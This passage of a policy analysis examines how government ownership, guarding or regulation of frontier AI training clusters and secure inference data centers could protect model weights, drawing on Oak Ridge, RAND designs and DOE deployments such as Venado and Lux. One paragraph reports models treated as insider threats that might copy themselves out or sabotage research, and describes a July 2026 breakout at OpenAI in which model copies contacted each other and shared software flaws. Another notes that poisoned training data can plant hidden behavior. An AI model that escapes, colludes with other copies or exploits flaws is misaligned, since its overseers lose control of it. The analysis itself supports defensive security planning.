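The Trump administration's policy has been closer to Poneman's idea. According to CSIS, the 2025 AI Action Plan and that year's One Big Beautiful Bill Act formalized a push for the national laboratories to work with frontier AI companies. IFP says that guidelines from CAISI and the National Security Agency for protecting model weights would be consistent with the plan. Gekker and colleagues point to section 1627 of the fiscal year 2026 defense authorization bill, which would have let the government use military AI contracts to set physical security and cybersecurity rules for companies, covering matters such as insider threats and suppliers. None of these measures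 would require a developer to move its models to a government site.

### Could the government get control without owning anything?

Cheng and Katzke think this gradual approach will continue. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), they distinguish total nationalization, in which the government takes full ownership and control, from a process in which it gains influence one step at a time. They list thirteen groups of measures, including oversight of daily operations, rules on who may work at a developer, cybersecurity requirements and share purchases. They expect the government to take full ownership only as a last resort, because it could meet its security needs in nearly every situation by combining a few of these measures.

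They give practical reasons. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories are closely tied to the rest of their business. American policy has also favored private companies since the 1980s. The best reply is that a frightened government can do things that look impossible beforehand. Aschenbrenner cited March 2020, when the country shut down within weeks and Congress approved trillions of dollars in spending.

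But Cheng and Katzke's objections apply mainly to buying companies. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own a data center, and Google's shareholders would still own Google. The harder question for that plan is whether government ownership adds enough to justify the cost.

Experience in other dangerous industries suggests that regulation can do much to improve security without government ownership. A 2025 RAND report on the security of frontier developers draws lessons from the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, where the government enforces security standards on organizations that it mostly does not own. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay on a web forum, compares AI to electricity. Every weapon depends on electricity, yet the government never took over the industry and remains an ordinary customer. The comparison does not account for how much more a thief would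 gain from a model's weights than from the plans of a power station.

Government ownership could also alarm China. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay in the Cairo Review of Global Affairs, argues that the more strongly Americans present frontier AI as a potential weapon, the more reason China has to see American developers as part of a national security project. Moving their work to a federal site would seem to confirm that view. Harris and Harris respond that private companies racing toward the same technology would provoke China anyway.

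Belfield shares the concern about China but considers a fully state-run project very unlikely. Buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would bring long legal and political fights. The government's main legal tool, the Defense Production Act, is designed to give federal orders priority, not to let officials run a company. Technology companies also make up about a third of the S&P 500's value, so cutting them off from the profits of AI could damage the whole stock market.

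Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies, modeled on the program that built the F-35 fighter, though he admits that program is notorious for delays and overspending. The partners would jointly pay for the clusters, and a lead contractor would work with contractors from the other participating countries. Belfield compares this plan with purely private and purely national projects on seven qualities. He ranks his own plan first on five, including safety and peacefulness, but ranks the national project first for security and his own plan last for feasibility.

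Belfield would place the clusters in the United States and have American security agencies run their physical, computer and personnel security. This role would be closer to the Army's in the Manhattan Project than to DOE's at Oak Ridge, where the operator does most of the security work. His legal reason for involving the government in vetting is that an American employer may turn away non-citizens only when the government requires it.

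## How could ownership, security and control be divided on a frontier training cluster?

Most of these proposals leave open who would buy the chips, who would approve an urgent software change and who would decide whether a model could leave the building. The answers could differ between parts of a cluster. For example, a government could own the land and the building while a developer owned all the equipment inside.

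Most ways of dividing ownership, security and control fall under three arrangements. In a full GOCO cluster, the government owns everything from the land to the chips, and a frontier developer operates the cluster and trains its models there under a contract like UT-Battelle's at Oak Ridge. At a guarded site, the government supplies the land, the building and the armed guards, and the developer brings its own chips. A secure inference facility is a much smaller, government-owned data center that can only store and run models that developers have trained elsewhere.

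*Three ways to divide a frontier cluster (this reference's own construction, extending the division of duties at Oak Ridge)*

| Part | Full GOCO cluster | Guarded site | Secure inference facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Government owns it | Government owns it and leases space to the developer | Government owns it |
| Power | Government owns the supply, operator runs it | Government owns the grid connection, developer owns the equipment feeding its chips | Government owns the supply |
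| Building | Government owns it, operator maintains it to federal rules | Government owns and maintains it, developer fits out its own halls to federal rules | Government owns it, operator maintains it |
| Chips | Government owns them, operator chooses them | Developer owns them | Government owns them, perhaps as a donation |
| Network | Operator runs it, federal official approves outside links | Developer runs it, government controls links that leave the building | One-way links that the builders fix in place |
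| Software | Operator writes and approves it within limits that a federal official accepts | Developer writes and approves it, government inspects it if the lease says so | Operator installs a fixed version, government approves any replacement |
| Training data | Operator chooses and screens it | Developer chooses and screens it | None on site |
| Weights | Operator trains and guards them, DOE approves any transfer out | Developer controls them, subject to exit rules in the lease | Developer supplies a copy, government controls where it goes next |
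| Staff access | Operator picks the staff, government clears them | Developer picks the staff, government clears anyone who enters | Government clears a very small staff |

The column for a full GOCO cluster follows the Oak Ridge contract closely. The other two columns are looser, because a lease or a pilot agreement could move several duties from one side to the other. Whoever holds the weights may not legally own them, so the contract would have to settle ownership separately.

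### Where the secure area ends

The government would have to protect some things it does not own, such as power equipment. An eavesdropper can learn something about a computation from small fluctuations on the power line that feeds it, so Thiergart and colleagues call for dedicated equipment that smooths them out. At a guarded site, the developer would own some of that equipment, and the government would depend on it.

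The draft standard also sets requirements for the building. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People must enter through a pair of interlocking doors designed to stop anyone from following them in, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Racks that hold the weights must sit inside metal enclosures that block radio signals. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if secret material is locked in approved containers, and within five if it is left out. A running cluster can't be locked in such containers, so the five-minute limit would probably apply, and guards would have to be stationed nearby.

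Researchers can't write or edit code on the machines that hold the model weights. They work on the wider network around those machines, where people and AI models can run experimental code in confined environments. Researchers can send only tested and signed code to the machines that hold the weights.

The wider network can reach other buildings, such as an office in San Francisco in Thiergart and colleagues' example. The link would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic. The office would also have to meet the same building rules as the cluster. The government would then have to own or lease the office too, or enforce its rules inside the developer's building. Even a full GOCO cluster may therefore require some regulation of private property if its researchers work elsewhere.

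Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even two encryption devices can protect a long-distance link against a leading state, so large data transfers between buildings would travel on encrypted drives. Developers that spread a training run across several data centers would have to change their methods. The draft speculates that some kinds of training could exchange updates by courier once a day. Otherwise the government would need a single enormous site and enough power to run it.

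Training data raises a different problem because it has to come from outside. An attacker can plant text or images that teach a model hidden behavior or trick an AI system checking the data. Under the standard, all outside material stays in a physically separate staging area until software has screened it and people have reviewed anything suspicious. Government ownership would not provide better detectors, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing one is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

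### Government guards around a company's chips

The guarded site is the cheapest way to put a training cluster under federal protection. The public would not have to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the developer could replace them as soon as better ones arrived. The developer would also bear the loss if the chips broke, so it would have a stronger reason to look after them than an operator has at Oak Ridge.

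But the developer would have to trust whoever controls the building, since they could in principle tamper with the machines inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a partial solution called confidential computing, in which hardware isolates a model's weights from the rest of the machine and produces a cryptographic proof of which program is running. The developer can withhold the key to its weights until it has checked the proof. The company that owns the hardware, or the agency that owns the building, could then host the model without being able to read its weights.

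The protection is incomplete. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the code checks and memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor instead of the AI chip itself. They add that the makers of such commercial systems do not promise protection against physical attacks on the hardware, which a landlord has more opportunity to carry out than almost anyone else.

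Divided responsibility is the other danger, as the separate guard and maintenance contracts at Y-12 showed. The lease would have to specify who repairs a failed camera overlooking the developer's hall, and how soon. The government would also have less leverage over a tenant than over an operator. It can impose new security directives on UT-Battelle without the company's consent, but a developer that disliked a new rule could wait for the lease to end and leave with its chips. A lease could give the government the same power, though possibly no developer would sign it.

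### A training run at a full GOCO cluster

Suppose a developer operates a DOE-owned cluster under a contract copied from Oak Ridge's, and the machines follow the task force's draft standard.

The developer decides what kind of model to train and how, but it can begin a large run only if the run fits the program and budget that DOE has authorized for the year. A federal official must also accept the remaining computer-security risk before the cluster goes into use. The government reimburses the operator's allowable costs, so it loses the money if the run produces a poor model. It would usually pay for ruined chips as well, but under *Responsibility and liability for Government property*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the contracting officer can shift that risk to the operator if the operator isn't managing the property as the contract requires.

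Three weeks into the run, a fault in the software that coordinates the chips starts crashing it. On a private cluster, engineers could log in and patch the fault. On this cluster, they write the repair on the wider network, test it, sign it and send it in. The operator decides whether to install the repair if it stays within the limits that the federal official accepted. If it would open a new connection or weaken a safeguard, the official must also approve it.

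A $10 billion cluster that stays useful for four years loses almost $7 million of its value every day it sits idle waiting for that answer, and in this case the government bears the loss. The developer loses time to its competitors, but if it rushes the repair and lets in an intruder, it is penalized through its fee. Oak Ridge's contract allows officials 30 days to respond to some disputed instructions, which would be far too slow here. DOE and the developer would need to agree beforehand on which kinds of repair the operator may make alone, and keep an official on call for the rest.

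Suppose that in the seventh week of a training run, the monitoring system shows an administrator's account copying checkpoints, the saved versions of a partly trained model, to a server where they aren't needed. The operator's security staff should cut off the account and the server without asking anyone. The contracting officer can halt the whole run. At Oak Ridge, any DOE employee can also stop work, but only in an emergency that threatens people or the environment. An AI contract would have to add the theft of model weights to the emergencies covered.

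Once the operator's counterintelligence officer alerts DOE headquarters, the developer wants to restart, since the alert may be a false alarm. DOE wants to know whether anything left the building. The FBI may want to leave the intruder undisturbed to find out who is behind the account. A federal official should decide when to restart, because the developer has the most to gain from concluding that nothing happened.

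If someone stole the checkpoints, the Oak Ridge terms would not make anyone pay much. The property clause covers equipment that the operator loses or damages, and copying a file does not lose or damage it. The largest fee cuts are for failures involving highly classified information, so they might not apply to unclassified weights. The theft would harm the country's security and, if the developer had the right to sell the model, the developer's business. A contract for AI would have to name the weights as protected material and set its own penalties.

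The model itself could also be the intruder. Thiergart and colleagues count a model as an insider threat if it tries to copy itself out or sabotage research, though their draft has no measures specific to this threat yet. In the July 2026 breakout at OpenAI, according to IFP, separate copies of the models found a way to contact each other, exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages and shared flaws they had found in software they all used. The operator of a GOCO cluster would have chosen both the training and the test environment, so it could hardly tell DOE that such a breakout was outside its control.

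When the run ends, the developer wants a copy of the finished model in its commercial data centers. The cluster's outgoing connection is too limited for a quick network transfer, so staff must load the weights onto encrypted drives. At least two authorized people must take part, including one from the small group with the deepest vetting. The system can enforce this rule by giving each person only part of a cryptographic key, so either can stop the transfer by refusing. DOE must also approve the transfer, because the operator may use government property only for the contract's work.

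The operator is responsible for the drives until they reach the commercial site. After that, a thief can target the weights there instead of at the federal site, and the commercial site may have reached only SL3. Whether to release the weights is DOE's most important security decision during the run. DOE and the developer are also more likely to disagree about it than about any other decision, since the developer earns nothing from a model that has to stay at the federal site.

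### RAND's design for running finished models

A facility that never trains a model avoids most of these disputes. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for such a facility, intended to reach SL5. The design leaves out almost everything that makes an ordinary data center flexible.

The design partitions the facility into compartments that can exchange only certain kinds of data. An intruder who took over the compartment that receives users' questions would still have to get into the one that holds the weights. One-way links called data diodes control the direction of traffic. A typical diode is an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other, and no equipment that could send a signal back. A question can come in through a diode, but the sender can't use the same link to pull a file out.

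Answers still have to leave, so the rules for passing data between compartments must be free of mistakes. RAND calls for formal verification of these rules, which means proving mathematically that they work as specified, and for similar methods on other critical components. Proofs are easier to complete for small, simple components, which is one reason to simplify the design. However, a proof covers only what the specification says, so it could fail to reveal a wrong assumption about the hardware.

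In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March conference presentation, Comer and Young (2026) make very similar choices. They began with the losses that the owner could not accept, then removed every step and feature the data center could do without. Their design, which they compare to a factory, tolerates delays and interruptions, runs fixed software, has no networking, restricts what people can carry in and keeps very few staff on site. They also concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has limited benefits. Comer works at RAND, so the two designs are not independent evidence for each other.

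In a passage that IFP quotes, RAND has "high confidence" that such a facility could keep weights, algorithms and users' data confidential and unaltered for five years. RAND says builders could use chips already on sale and would need no research breakthroughs. Two years earlier, it had considered SL5 not yet achievable. The newer claim covers a much easier task, since the facility runs finished models on software that rarely changes. It is also a judgment about a design, and RAND recommends detailed engineering and a prototype as the next steps.

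The cost is modest by the standards of frontier AI. IFP reports a RAND estimate of $277 million to $345 million for a larger version of the $37 million to $50 million proof of concept. The larger version would cost less than 4 percent as much as the $10 billion cluster in the example above. IFP also says a complete rack of leading AI hardware can cost more than $3 million. At that price, the entire proof-of-concept budget would buy at most about 16 racks.

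The restrictions that protect the weights also limit what the facility can do. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make it unsuitable for most other uses. It could not serve millions of customers or let researchers test new ideas daily. It also can't protect the weights before they arrive. Authorized users could still collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them, though a short list of vetted users would make that harder.

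IFP wants outside inspectors to practice checking compliance with AI agreements in a separate data center, because inspection equipment could give attackers and disloyal staff another way into the training cluster.

### Problems that a government owner would inherit

A government that bought a frontier cluster would buy the same chips as everyone else. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to control access to their own memory, encrypt the data that passes between them and block unauthorized code, without relying on the rest of the machine. Chip designers have to include these features before they send a design to the factory, so a buyer who asks for them afterward has to wait for a later generation of chips. Testing a sample of chips on delivery can show whether the promised features work.

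Even if a cluster runs only approved software, an attacker may be able to leak data by combining operations that the operator has authorized individually. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. One response is to allow only larger, pre-assembled operations whose parts engineers have checked together, but this makes the cluster harder to program.

Insiders would remain a threat whoever owned the cluster. Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, and RAND lists 44 ways to steal the research insights behind frontier models. Compartmentalizing information, as the Manhattan Project did, would limit the damage, but a team works more slowly when its members can't discuss one another's problems.

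Remote access could defeat the arrangement if it left copies of the weights outside the federal site. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though increasingly only data centers would hold them. If a developer moved its main cluster to a federal site but kept such copies, thieves would target the laptops instead.

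### Could regulation or a contract do the same job?

A GOCO cluster would come with armed guards, government clearances, counterintelligence support and classified information about threats. None of these legally requires the government to own the machines.

Companies own most American nuclear power reactors and protect them with armed guards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells the companies what kind of attack to prepare for and tests whether their guards can stop it. A law could impose the same requirements on AI data centers. A company's guards still couldn't stop some attacks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. A company can't run its own air defenses, but the armed forces can defend a privately owned data center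 as well as a government-owned one.

Gekker and colleagues propose helping AI companies obtain facility clearances from the Pentagon's security agency, which already oversees private defense contractors. The government could give researchers in sensitive jobs full clearances, or it could investigate them only for particular risks, such as links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. Ordinary hiring checks miss some of these risks. Gekker and colleagues cite North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs in the United States, sometimes working through company laptops that accomplices kept running for them.

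A cleared company can also receive classified warnings. IFP wants the FBI, the National Security Agency and the CIA to track foreign spying on AI companies, run operations to mislead the spies, and help the companies improve their monitoring, internal compartments and physical surveillance. It proposes a classified presidential directive to organize this work. The companies would keep their own data centers.

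Making companies accept the rules that go with the help is harder. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, draws lessons from other dangerous industries and compares four approaches for AI.

| Approach | Who would have to comply | Expected security | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High |
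| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want federal customers | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that volunteer | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Nobody | Low | Low |

Under the strictest approach, Congress would create a new institute in the Department of Commerce. Developers would register their models and submit security plans. Inspectors would visit, government hackers would test the defenses, and the institute could suspend a developer's operations. Mitch and colleagues think this approach has the best chance of stopping a state attacker, though their ratings are informed guesses about systems nobody has yet built for AI. They did not rate government ownership, but this approach would give the government most of the powers it has over an operator at Oak Ridge.

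Contracts can provide some of the same powers without a new law. *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives*, a DOE contracting rule, extends fee cuts for security failures beyond management-and-operating contracts. But the rule applies only to companies that want DOE's business, and a developer with large commercial revenue can decline that business.

Some supply chain defects are also easier to address through regulation than through government purchasing. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research group IAPS, proposes that the Department of Commerce map where data center components come from, then use trade rules and export licenses to discourage purchases from China. Such rules would reach every data center they cover, whereas buying safer parts for a government cluster protects only that cluster.

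Regulation also leaves the company to pay for any losses, whereas at a GOCO cluster the government would pay for broken chips and wasted time. DOE would be supervising a site it owned, and because failures there would embarrass it, it would have more reason than an outside regulator to overlook a security lapse such as a broken camera.

Ownership gives the government some powers that a regulator lacks. The government can replace a failing operator without moving the machines, whereas a regulator that closes a private cluster leaves it idle. It can also build a cluster before any developer wants to move in. It needs Congress to provide the money but not to pass a regulatory law. These are advantages in an emergency, when a developer might need a secure place for its weights within days.

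They matter most at the secure inference facility. Few commercial customers would pay for a slow, inflexible data center, and the users RAND has in mind are largely public bodies, so companies have little reason to build one. Companies are already building training clusters with their own money. If Congress were willing to pass enforceable rules, those rules, combined with clearances and intelligence support, could give these clusters most of the same protection.

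## What have AI systems at the national laboratories already shown?

No frontier developer has moved its training to a government site. But since January 2025 DOE and its operators have made several smaller deals with AI and computer companies, and in each one the parties had to decide who owns the machine, whose models it runs, who operates it and who guards it.

| System | Who owns the machine | Whose models it runs | Who operates it | Who guards it |
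|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado, at Los Alamos | The government | OpenAI's | Triad, which runs the laboratory for NNSA | The laboratory's protective force, a subcontractor |
| NNSA's cloud for nuclear secrets | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | NNSA together with Amazon Web Services | Undisclosed |
| Lux, at Oak Ridge | A private company, which leases it to the laboratory | Its users' | UT-Battelle, the laboratory's operator | A guard company that DOE hires |
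| Equinox and Solstice, at Argonne | Unclear | None announced | Argonne's staff | Argonne's site security |

### OpenAI's model on Venado

Los Alamos installed the Venado supercomputer in 2024, at first for unclassified science. It has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each combining an ordinary processor with an AI processor, and 920 chips with only ordinary processors. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) ranked it the 19th-fastest computer in the world that August.

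OpenAI announced its deal with the laboratories on January 30, 2025. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), it promised to work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado. Scientists at all three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) would share it. OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" for work on nuclear security, and said its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. It did not say whether it could veto a use. OpenAI can't monitor how people use the model on a closed network from its own offices, so any check would depend on those cleared researchers.

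The most detailed account of the delivery is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, by Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos in January 2026. He writes that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of o3, then the company's newest reasoning model. Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI described the delivery in its own announcement, so the story depends on one outlet, whose parent company has a partnership agreement with OpenAI. Keating doesn't report who loaded the files, whether OpenAI had encrypted them, or what happened to the drives afterward.

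Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory first used the model for many kinds of research. The laboratory then moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network so that they could use the model for weapons research. On August 28, it announced that o3 was running there and listed the aging of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats among the planned uses. The computers have no connection to the internet. Scientists type questions at their desks, much as the public does with ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the model.

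The laboratory does not trust even a closed network with some of its most sensitive nuclear data, so it keeps that data on magnetic tapes, which a robot fetches from a shelf when someone needs them.

Moving Venado to the classified side cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using the machine. That was one big reason for ordering two new AI supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Officials told Keating to expect both in the summer of 2026. In July, however, NNSA said they should be operating in 2027 and 2028, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA announces new supercomputer plans for Los Alamos* (2026). Mission will do only classified work. A developer that moved its main cluster into a secure facility would also have to either stop any research that needed the internet or uncleared staff or get a second machine for it, and it might wait just as long for that machine.

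### How much does Venado prove?

OpenAI agreed to put its model weights on a machine that it neither owned nor ran. Developers have strong commercial reasons to refuse this, so OpenAI's consent is evidence that at least one developer will trust a laboratory's operator and guards with a finished model. Scientists at three laboratories wanted to use the model as soon as it arrived, which also shows that a private model can be useful on a network with no outside connection.

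The Los Alamos deployment is weaker evidence about protecting a developer's most valuable secrets. o3 was already a commercial product, and other copies served the public from ordinary data centers. A foreign intelligence service that wanted o3 could have attacked one of those data centers instead. The classified network mainly protected the nuclear data that scientists fed into the model. Nobody has publicly reported a theft of the weights from Los Alamos, but a theft could go unreported for years, as Klaus Fuchs's spying there did.

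It is also unclear whether the laboratory is keeping its model current. Keating's article, published eleven months after the delivery, mentions no model newer than o3. The laboratory may have installed others without announcing them. If it hasn't, its scientists have been using the same model for more than a year and a half. Someone has to bring in each new version by hand or by some equally controlled route, and the laboratory has to test it before anyone relies on it for weapons work. This is manageable for a model that changes once or twice a year.

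The two announcements also leave open who owns the copy on Venado and who would have to erase it if the partnership ended. These questions would be harder to settle for a copy that the laboratory had trained further on weapons data, because it would presumably contain Restricted Data and could not go back to OpenAI.

### A commercial cloud for nuclear secrets

On June 30, 2026, NNSA announced a cloud service for weapons work, which lets users at its laboratories, plants and other sites share a pool of computers over a network. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA launches Secret/Restricted Data Enterprise Cloud Environment* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, as the agency's partner. The service handles Restricted Data up to Secret, the middle of the three main classification levels, and supports engineering, simulation and data analysis.

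NNSA calls it the first cloud to receive "enterprise authorization" for such data. Authorizing the whole enterprise at once presumably saves each site from repeating much of the federal risk review that a new system needs, but one overlooked flaw could affect many sites. Groves kept the Manhattan Project's sites ignorant of each other's work, while this cloud is meant to help their successors share tools. NNSA says the design still maintains the necessary boundaries between them.

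NNSA did not say where the hardware is or who owns it, which would be the most useful information for AI. Amazon's executive spoke only of "purpose-built government cloud infrastructure." If Amazon owns the machines and houses them in its own buildings, the government already trusts a contractor-owned facility with some of its nuclear weapons secrets, and it would be hard to argue that model weights need a government-owned one. If Amazon's machines are in a federal building, the cloud is closer to the guarded site described in the previous section. The announcement is consistent with both arrangements, so it does not yet support either side of the argument over ownership.

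NNSA plans to run its first projects for the Genesis Mission in the cloud. President Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025 and put DOE in charge. The department is to connect its supercomputers, AI systems and scientific data into one national research platform.

### Lux, the supercomputer that Oak Ridge leases

The order also told DOE to set up standard ways of working with companies that have advanced AI or computing. By May 2026 the department had signed agreements with 24 of them, including NVIDIA, AMD, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, described these as business deals that avoid a long process. "The government is not going to design the new biggest machines," he said at a conference that month, adding that it would not build them either. His remarks appear in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership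 Model* (2026).

The clearest example is Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that uses chips from AMD, NVIDIA's main American competitor in AI processors. Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at the laboratory, told GovCIO Media that Oak Ridge is leasing the machine. The laboratory operates Lux and supplies the data, floor space, power and cooling. Oak Ridge says AMD is investing in the machine alongside DOE. The cloud company Oracle and the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise helped develop it.

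Lux's chips are privately owned, although the government usually owns the equipment that UT-Battelle buys for Oak Ridge. A guarded site would also have private chips, but a laboratory operator runs Lux, as it would a full GOCO cluster. None of the three arrangements in the previous section combines private chips with a laboratory operator. Because UT-Battelle runs Lux, DOE can impose new security rules through the existing contract, whereas at a guarded site it would have to wait for the tenant to agree.

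A lease also creates security problems. The owner may want to send in its technicians for repairs, and may expect to get back failed parts and, when the lease ends, the whole machine. For a cluster holding frontier weights, the lease would have to let the laboratory keep or destroy every storage drive and specify who pays for them.

DOE announced Lux in October 2025 together with a larger machine, Discovery, which it expects in 2028. TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers* puts the pair at more than $1 billion, without separating AMD's contribution from the public's. Lux was due in early 2026, but by May Tourassi expected it in July. It was still under construction in July, when StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux becomes the first Genesis Mission supercomputer* gave October as the expected start for the first funded projects. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up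 its new Lux supercomputer*, reported it live on November 20.

Lux took about thirteen months from announcement to opening, roughly three times as long as planned but still quick for a government supercomputer, partly because it used chips that AMD already sold. Discovery depends on a later generation of chips and will take about three years.

In November, Lux entered the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The ranking measures how fast a machine solves a large set of equations at high numerical precision. AI training mostly uses lower precision, so the result is a poor guide to how Lux would compare with a developer's cluster.

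### Argonne's larger machines

NVIDIA and Oracle agreed in October 2025 to build two machines at Argonne National Laboratory, a DOE science laboratory near Chicago. Equinox will have 10,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and Solstice will have 100,000. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes Solstice as the largest AI supercomputer in the department's laboratories. Solstice would have about 39 times as many AI chips as Venado, and they would be of a newer generation.

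Oracle also agreed to give DOE's scientists immediate access to other AI computers during construction. If those machines are in Oracle's own data centers, as seems likely, the government owns nothing there and is an ordinary cloud customer.

The ownership of Solstice is less clear. Verdict reports that a public-private partnership is building it and that the participating companies are proposing uses for it. That suggests companies will share the machine with government scientists, but Verdict doesn't report how they will divide the time or the cost. Argonne will house both systems on its campus, so the government will at least control the site.

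Neither Equinox nor Solstice has a confirmed opening date. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026. When Lux opened in November, Amir called it the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. Equinox belongs to the same program, so it had apparently missed its date by more than four months. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* noted that the original announcement gave no date for Solstice.

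### What the $5 billion is for

In July 2026, at the first Genesis Mission summit in Washington, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to expand the program. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) describes the money as support for a wide range of research, starting with 278 projects that DOE named that week, rather than as an order for AI clusters. Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 of the projects, on topics such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026).

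Kratsios also set national challenges for researchers to work on using the mission's computers and data. For example, people studying the causes of chronic disease will be able to use records from the health department and the Environmental Protection Agency. Other challenges include detecting biological threats, designing weapons systems faster and building laboratories that AI runs by itself.

Some companies are paying to take part. Microsoft promised $60 million, including $40 million in credit for researchers to use its cloud and AI services over three years and $20 million for engineering and support. The credits will move some government science onto Microsoft's privately owned computers.

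None of this creates a secure facility for frontier models. The commitments fund scientists' use of AI, but they don't include a competition to operate a frontier cluster or a security standard for one. Even if DOE spent the whole $5 billion on chips, the money would cover only half of the $10 billion example cluster from the previous section. DOE's separate plan to let companies build AI data centers on its land might bring in more hardware, but those data centers would be private.

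### One target in place of two

Bringing AI companies into the laboratories also puts commercial AI secrets and nuclear weapons information in the same place, and foreign governments want both. Work such as preparing data and training models often happens outside the classified networks. CSIS warns that if a laboratory and a developer share less restricted networks, a hacker looking for commercial AI secrets could also obtain information related to nuclear weapons.

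Officials who found an intruder on a shared network could not easily tell whether the intruder wanted a company's model or was scouting nuclear systems. CSIS fears that the United States might mistake an ordinary commercial theft for a threat to the nuclear deterrent and retaliate accordingly. The same uncertainty may discourage some attackers, who would risk a much harsher response.

Others would look for an easier way in. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has used compromised cloud accounts and stolen API keys (codes that identify a program to an online service) to take data from valuable targets. CSIS worries most about the American Science Cloud. Oak Ridge is leading work on this system, which will let the laboratories, universities and companies share data, models and computers. CSIS wants strict identity checks for every member and the most sensitive data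 kept inside the laboratories.

These dangers are plausible, but CSIS offers no case of a hacker who reached a laboratory through an AI partner. Hackers who broke into OpenAI's offices would not find a network link to Venado, because the weights were carried in by briefcase. They might still look for OpenAI's cleared researchers, who know something about the installation and whom a foreign service could try to recruit. Lux and the American Science Cloud are more exposed because they are meant to serve large numbers of outside scientists.

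The warning is a reason to build a frontier cluster away from the weapons laboratories, or at least to give it separate networks and staff. The government would then have to recruit some guards and cleared workers for the cluster, which Los Alamos already has. Distance would reduce the risk of accidental exposure more than the risk of escalation, since an attack on any federally owned cluster could look like an attack on the state.

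### Has anyone trained a frontier model at a laboratory?

No developer is publicly known to have trained a frontier model at a national laboratory. OpenAI trained o3 before it was installed on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so the laboratory has avoided most of the disputes that a training run would cause, such as who approves an urgent repair and whether the new model may leave the site.

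Venado is closest to RAND's secure inference facility, but RAND designed its facility around protecting the model weights from the start, whereas Los Alamos moved a general-purpose supercomputer to a protected network for scientists from three laboratories. Venado is better evidence on whether a classified site can make good use of a commercial model than on whether that site could reach SL5.

The machines at Argonne come closer on hardware. According to Verdict, NVIDIA's software will allow Equinox and Solstice to train large frontier models as well as run them. But both machines are meant to give many researchers access for open science, while a developer training its best model would want thousands of chips for weeks or months with everyone else kept out. A GOCO cluster would need to combine a classified network with the capacity to train frontier models, and the existing projects keep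 these separate. Venado runs a finished model on a classified network, while the laboratories plan their largest training machine for open research.

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act gave DOE $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on what the law calls "transformational artificial intelligence models," CSIS reports. That is far less than the billions now invested in a set of frontier weights, and it must also pay for organizing decades of scientific data into a form AI can learn from.

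A trial of secure training could be much smaller than Solstice. A developer could use its own cleared staff to train a model on a closed part of a laboratory's machine. The model would be well behind the developer's best, so the loss would be tolerable if someone stole the weights. The trial would show how long it takes to get federal approval for a software fix, whether researchers can work on a separate network, and how the two sides handle a finished model that the developer wants to take away.

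The developer would have to bring most of the expertise. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that, for the first time on a really big scale, the laboratories were "not in a leadership role." In 1943 the Army could send DuPont to the University of Chicago to learn the science, but a laboratory that wanted to train a frontier model today would have to learn how from the developers. So far, OpenAI has brought Los Alamos a finished model.

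## Could the government pay for a frontier cluster and keep it current?

Developers could teach a national laboratory how to train a frontier model, but the public would still have to pay for a full GOCO cluster and keep paying to replace its chips.

### DOE's budget and the companies' budgets

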